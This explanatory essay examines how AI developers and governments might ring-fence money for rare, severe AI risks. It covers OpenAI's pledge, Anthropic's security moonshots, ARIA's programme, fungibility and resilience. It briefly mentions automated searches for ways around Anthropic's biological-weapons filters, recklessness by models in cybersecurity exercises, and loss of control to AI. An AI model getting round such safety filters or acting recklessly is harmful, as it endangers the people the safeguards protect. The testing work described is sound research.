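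Committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works isn't necessarily wasteful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan models a regulator that must do this and compares it with one that knows how safety research works but must also use fixed shares. If safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the first regulator's best choice leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the second's. The result comes from a simulation with assumed risks, so it can't show that 20% was the right figure for OpenAI. But it does count against the argument that a company must wait for clearer science before committing.

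### Other commitments and what became of them

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked for much more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Outsiders can't check who has done so because developers don't publish spending by type of risk. The proposal covers ordinary failures as well as catastrophes, so a company could meet the target by funding A and B but not C.

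Actual spending on severe risks seems to have been far lower. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimates that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research, broadly defined. That was about 0.3% of the venture capital invested in AI start-ups in 2024. The estimate is rough, and some of the research might achieve little. But Fox argues that even a large effort that failed would be useful, because governments would learn that they could not rely on a technical solution.

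At Anthropic, for example, managers openly moved resources toward a rare, severe danger, an attack by some of the best-resourced hackers in the world. In February 2026 the company committed to starting one to three "moonshot" security projects, and by early April it had chosen two. One was a small-scale trial of how its work would function under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a way to verify that an AI's answers come from a particular model, so that nobody could secretly swap or alter the model.

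In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the security trial from 15 May to 30 September. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company moved the resources to more immediate security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The goal's earlier wording, archived in *Previous goals* (2026), already said that the company might drop the trial in favour of other work, depending on what the first stage showed.

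In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved both goals. It had built a prototype of the secure environment but had done less on physical security than planned, again because it put other work first. The verification project had already caught one rare, harmless fault. A strict ring fence would have kept the first project on schedule but also blocked a change that may have made the company safer. The published deadline may have helped, since the company had to explain the delay and still finished the work.

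The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, kept the money in place but changed its purpose. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out a four-year, £59 million plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would use mathematical proofs to keep other AI systems within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid.

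ARIA has since dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems of this kind. It has expanded work on the mathematical tools and moved most of its applied work to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. It let existing projects finish but cancelled a planned second round of funding for uses such as electricity grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI had advanced faster than expected, and the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved wrong.

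A fund tied to the original plan would have kept paying for a project whose assumptions had failed. But a fund with a purpose broad enough to allow this change could also allow a worse one. For example, a reserve for C might become a reserve for "AI security", and then be spent on protecting customer accounts, without anyone breaking a rule.

### How much of the money is extra?

Reserved money can replace money that an organization would have spent anyway. Suppose the managers had underestimated C's expected harm by half and planned to spend $1.1 million on C. If the board then reserved $1 million for C, the managers could cut their own spending on it to $100,000, and total spending on C would not change. A $2 million reserve would add only $900,000 for C, and the other $1.1 million would in effect go to A and B.

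Earmarked public money has the same weakness. A government that dedicates lottery profits to schools can cut what it gives them from general taxes. Research on grants to local governments often finds that the recipients cut their own spending by less than the grant. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands. The amount that sticks varies too widely between programmes to predict how much would stick in AI safety.

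If managers planned to spend nothing on C, as in the break-even calculation, they have no spending on C to cut, but they can still charge shared costs to the reserve. For instance, better network security might protect against both B and C. Paying for it from C's reserve would free up money in B's budget, and the accounts would still show the full $2 million going to C. An auditor would need to know what the developer spent on such measures before the reserve existed.

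### Taking money from present harms

If the total budget stayed the same, reserving money for C would expose people to more harm from A and B. With $2 million reserved, the developer would make about 1,450 more wrong refunds a year than if it spent nothing on C, and B's yearly chance would rise from 2.2% to 3.7%. These increases are fairly certain, but the reserve's benefit depends on a disputed estimate.

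In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) worries that attention to human extinction can crowd out work on safety problems that engineers can already measure and reduce. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 AI safety papers published up to November 2023 and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction. This suggests that extinction did not dominate published research by then, but it isn't evidence about company budgets. Kasirzadeh also argues that visible progress on present problems can help sustain support for long-term work.

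The developer could instead pay for the reserve with new money. If it added $2 million to its $6 million budget and spent all the extra money on C, A and B would keep their $3 million each. The extra money would reduce expected harm by about $6.3 million if the higher estimate of C were right and by about $63,000 if the lower one were. It would prevent more harm than it cost if the higher estimate had at least a 31% chance of being right. Spending the same $2 million on A and B would prevent less than $1.8 million of harm.

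New money for C also has to come from somewhere. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares serving fewer customers with slowing research on more capable models as ways to free computing power for safety. Slowing that research tends to hurt customers less when a developer already puts most of its computing power into research. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At that share, taking the power from research is the better option under the paper's model. On those figures, a larger fund for C need not take anything from work on refund errors. Competition could still make a company unwilling to slow its research, even if doing so would hurt customers very little.

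### Success that nobody can see

A fund for C would have almost no direct evidence of whether it worked. C would almost certainly not happen within a decade even if nobody spent anything on it, so an excellent fund and a useless one would probably have the same record. Managers who look for results will find them more easily with A.

The fund can set intermediate goals that outsiders can check. According to Anthropic, its automated search for ways around its biological weapons filters matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of the weeks or months people had needed. This is evidence that testing has improved, though not that an attack has become less likely.

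Clean results are harder to interpret. Anthropic also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. The checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running them routinely. A later check of another sample found nothing either. Stopping may well have been right, since a redundant check wastes money. But a check for a very rare problem would also usually find nothing, so a manager who cuts checks that find nothing will tend to cut the ones meant for failures like C.

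### Insiders and labels

The people who run a fund can come to serve their own interests. Because they know most about the danger, they may decide what counts as severe, award grants to colleagues and resist evidence that the money is no longer needed. OpenAI's team seems to have had the opposite problem, with too little power to keep its resources. A fund needs enough independence to keep its money through quarterly budget reviews, but others need a way to overrule it when it is wrong.

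A company can defeat a reserve more simply by calling ordinary work "safety" and counting it towards the target. Some research does serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, better methods for making a model follow instructions can make it safer and easier to sell. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which could include many kinds of work.

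The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code, or donate the computing power to outside safety organizations. Regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, so they would check instead whether the company had published the work. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its rivals.

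The share would start at around 5%, low enough that companies would do little damage if they misused all of it. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work seemed to be improving safety, then raise the share to perhaps 25%. The AI Futures Project accepts that companies might keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, making it less useful.

Some work on C is also poorly suited to publication. A detailed account of how a model could help with a cyberattack might help an attacker, and Anthropic already removes some details of its safeguards from its public roadmap for similar reasons. An auditor with access to the unpublished work could check it, but would then have to make a judgement, which publication was meant to avoid.

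### Resilience to failures nobody predicted

Planners can reserve money for C only if they know that C exists. British planners prepared for pandemic influenza, and the last National Risk Register before COVID-19 said that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths, according to the evidence in Ord's proposal. Money ring-fenced for influenza would have helped with COVID-19 only where the preparations overlapped.

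In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences, with more emphasis on resilience, which they call the most neglected. Resilience is the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. For instance, a hospital with working backups can recover from a cyberattack even if nobody foresaw it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer worms, which once caused billions of dollars of damage. The main response was to make systems harder to attack through better software updates, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They suggest governments could now pay for similar work at schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track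 dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

A developer that badly underestimates C can still benefit from protection bought for another reason, if it also works against C. Suppose the managers spend their $3 million for B on a resilience measure that works as well as any other against B, and a quarter as strongly against C. C's expected harm then falls from $10 million to $6.9 million. The total is $11.3 million instead of $14.5 million, nearly as low as the $11.0 million from the best split between separate safeguards. But managers who ignored C might not buy the measure if it were less effective against B than a specialised safeguard.

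Resilience can't reverse a disaster that leaves no survivors, and it works less well when damage spreads faster than people can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites. They argue from history and don't measure how much harm each dollar would prevent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), whose cases include loss of control to AI decision-makers, treats resilience measures as a complement to controls on the models.

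Paying for resilience has the same problems as C. The benefits go mostly to people outside the company, and many organizations have to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government has underinvested in resilience partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier than coordinating agencies, hospitals and utilities. Resilience may therefore need its own ring-fenced money, and a public fund would suit it better than a reserve inside one company.

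### Designing a fund

A developer could reserve money for evaluation only. In the case with two estimates, suppose a perfect test costing $250,000 could show which estimate is right, and the developer would then divide the remaining $5.75 million to minimize expected harm. Compared with spending nothing on C, the test would lower expected harm if the higher estimate had more than about a 9% chance of being right. For a $500,000 reserve for safeguards to lower expected harm, that chance would have to be more than 26%. If the test showed that C was negligible, the remaining money could go back to A and B.

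Real tests for a failure like C are much weaker than this. The calculation also assumes that managers act on the result. If they would dismiss a bad result the way they dismissed the higher estimate, the $250,000 would achieve nothing. The board could address this by deciding in advance how much to spend on safeguards if the result is bad.

Another option is to require a minimum number of tests for every severe failure mode. At $100 a run, 300 runs for each of 20 failure modes would cost $600,000, and finding no failures would show only that each failure rate was below about 1% in that test. Raising the minimum to 3,000 runs would lower that limit to about 0.1% but use the whole $6 million. A minimum is therefore most useful for finding severe failures that are common in situations nobody has tried, like the recklessness in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

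Putting the money under outside control would address the weakness of OpenAI's pledge. Ord proposed that the British government appoint a Chief Risk Officer with £4.14 million to start making changes. An independent institute that could raise its own funds would advise the officer. Fox proposes a government-backed international fund for alignment research. Fox estimates that 1% of public research spending in the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes would increase the world's total funding for this research almost tenfold.

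Outside control of assessment is a weaker safeguard than outside control of the money. Anthropic says the trust that can request outside reviews of its Risk Reports must also approve the reviewers. A review could expose neglect of C, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to move money. Outsiders who do control the money may prefer safeguards that are easy to explain. One solution is to let them protect the total and leave the choice of projects to specialists.

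The think tank IFP suggests a trigger instead of a standing reserve. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, policy would encourage companies to shift resources from the risky work to safety, resilience or wider use of AI. This avoids setting money aside while the danger is remote, but it depends on noticing in time that the threshold has been passed. It would also do little for research that takes years, since a company can move computing power in a day but can't train a team of specialists that fast.

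An expiry date prevents a fund from continuing out of habit after the evidence has changed. But it also lets managers drop the fund in a quiet year, which is when protected money is supposed to help. The board could reduce this risk by asking people outside the management team to decide whether the fund should end, and by publishing their decision before the money returns to the general budget. A fixed-term fund also needs a minimum spend for each year, so that nobody can put off most of the spending until the final year, as one reading of OpenAI's pledge allowed.
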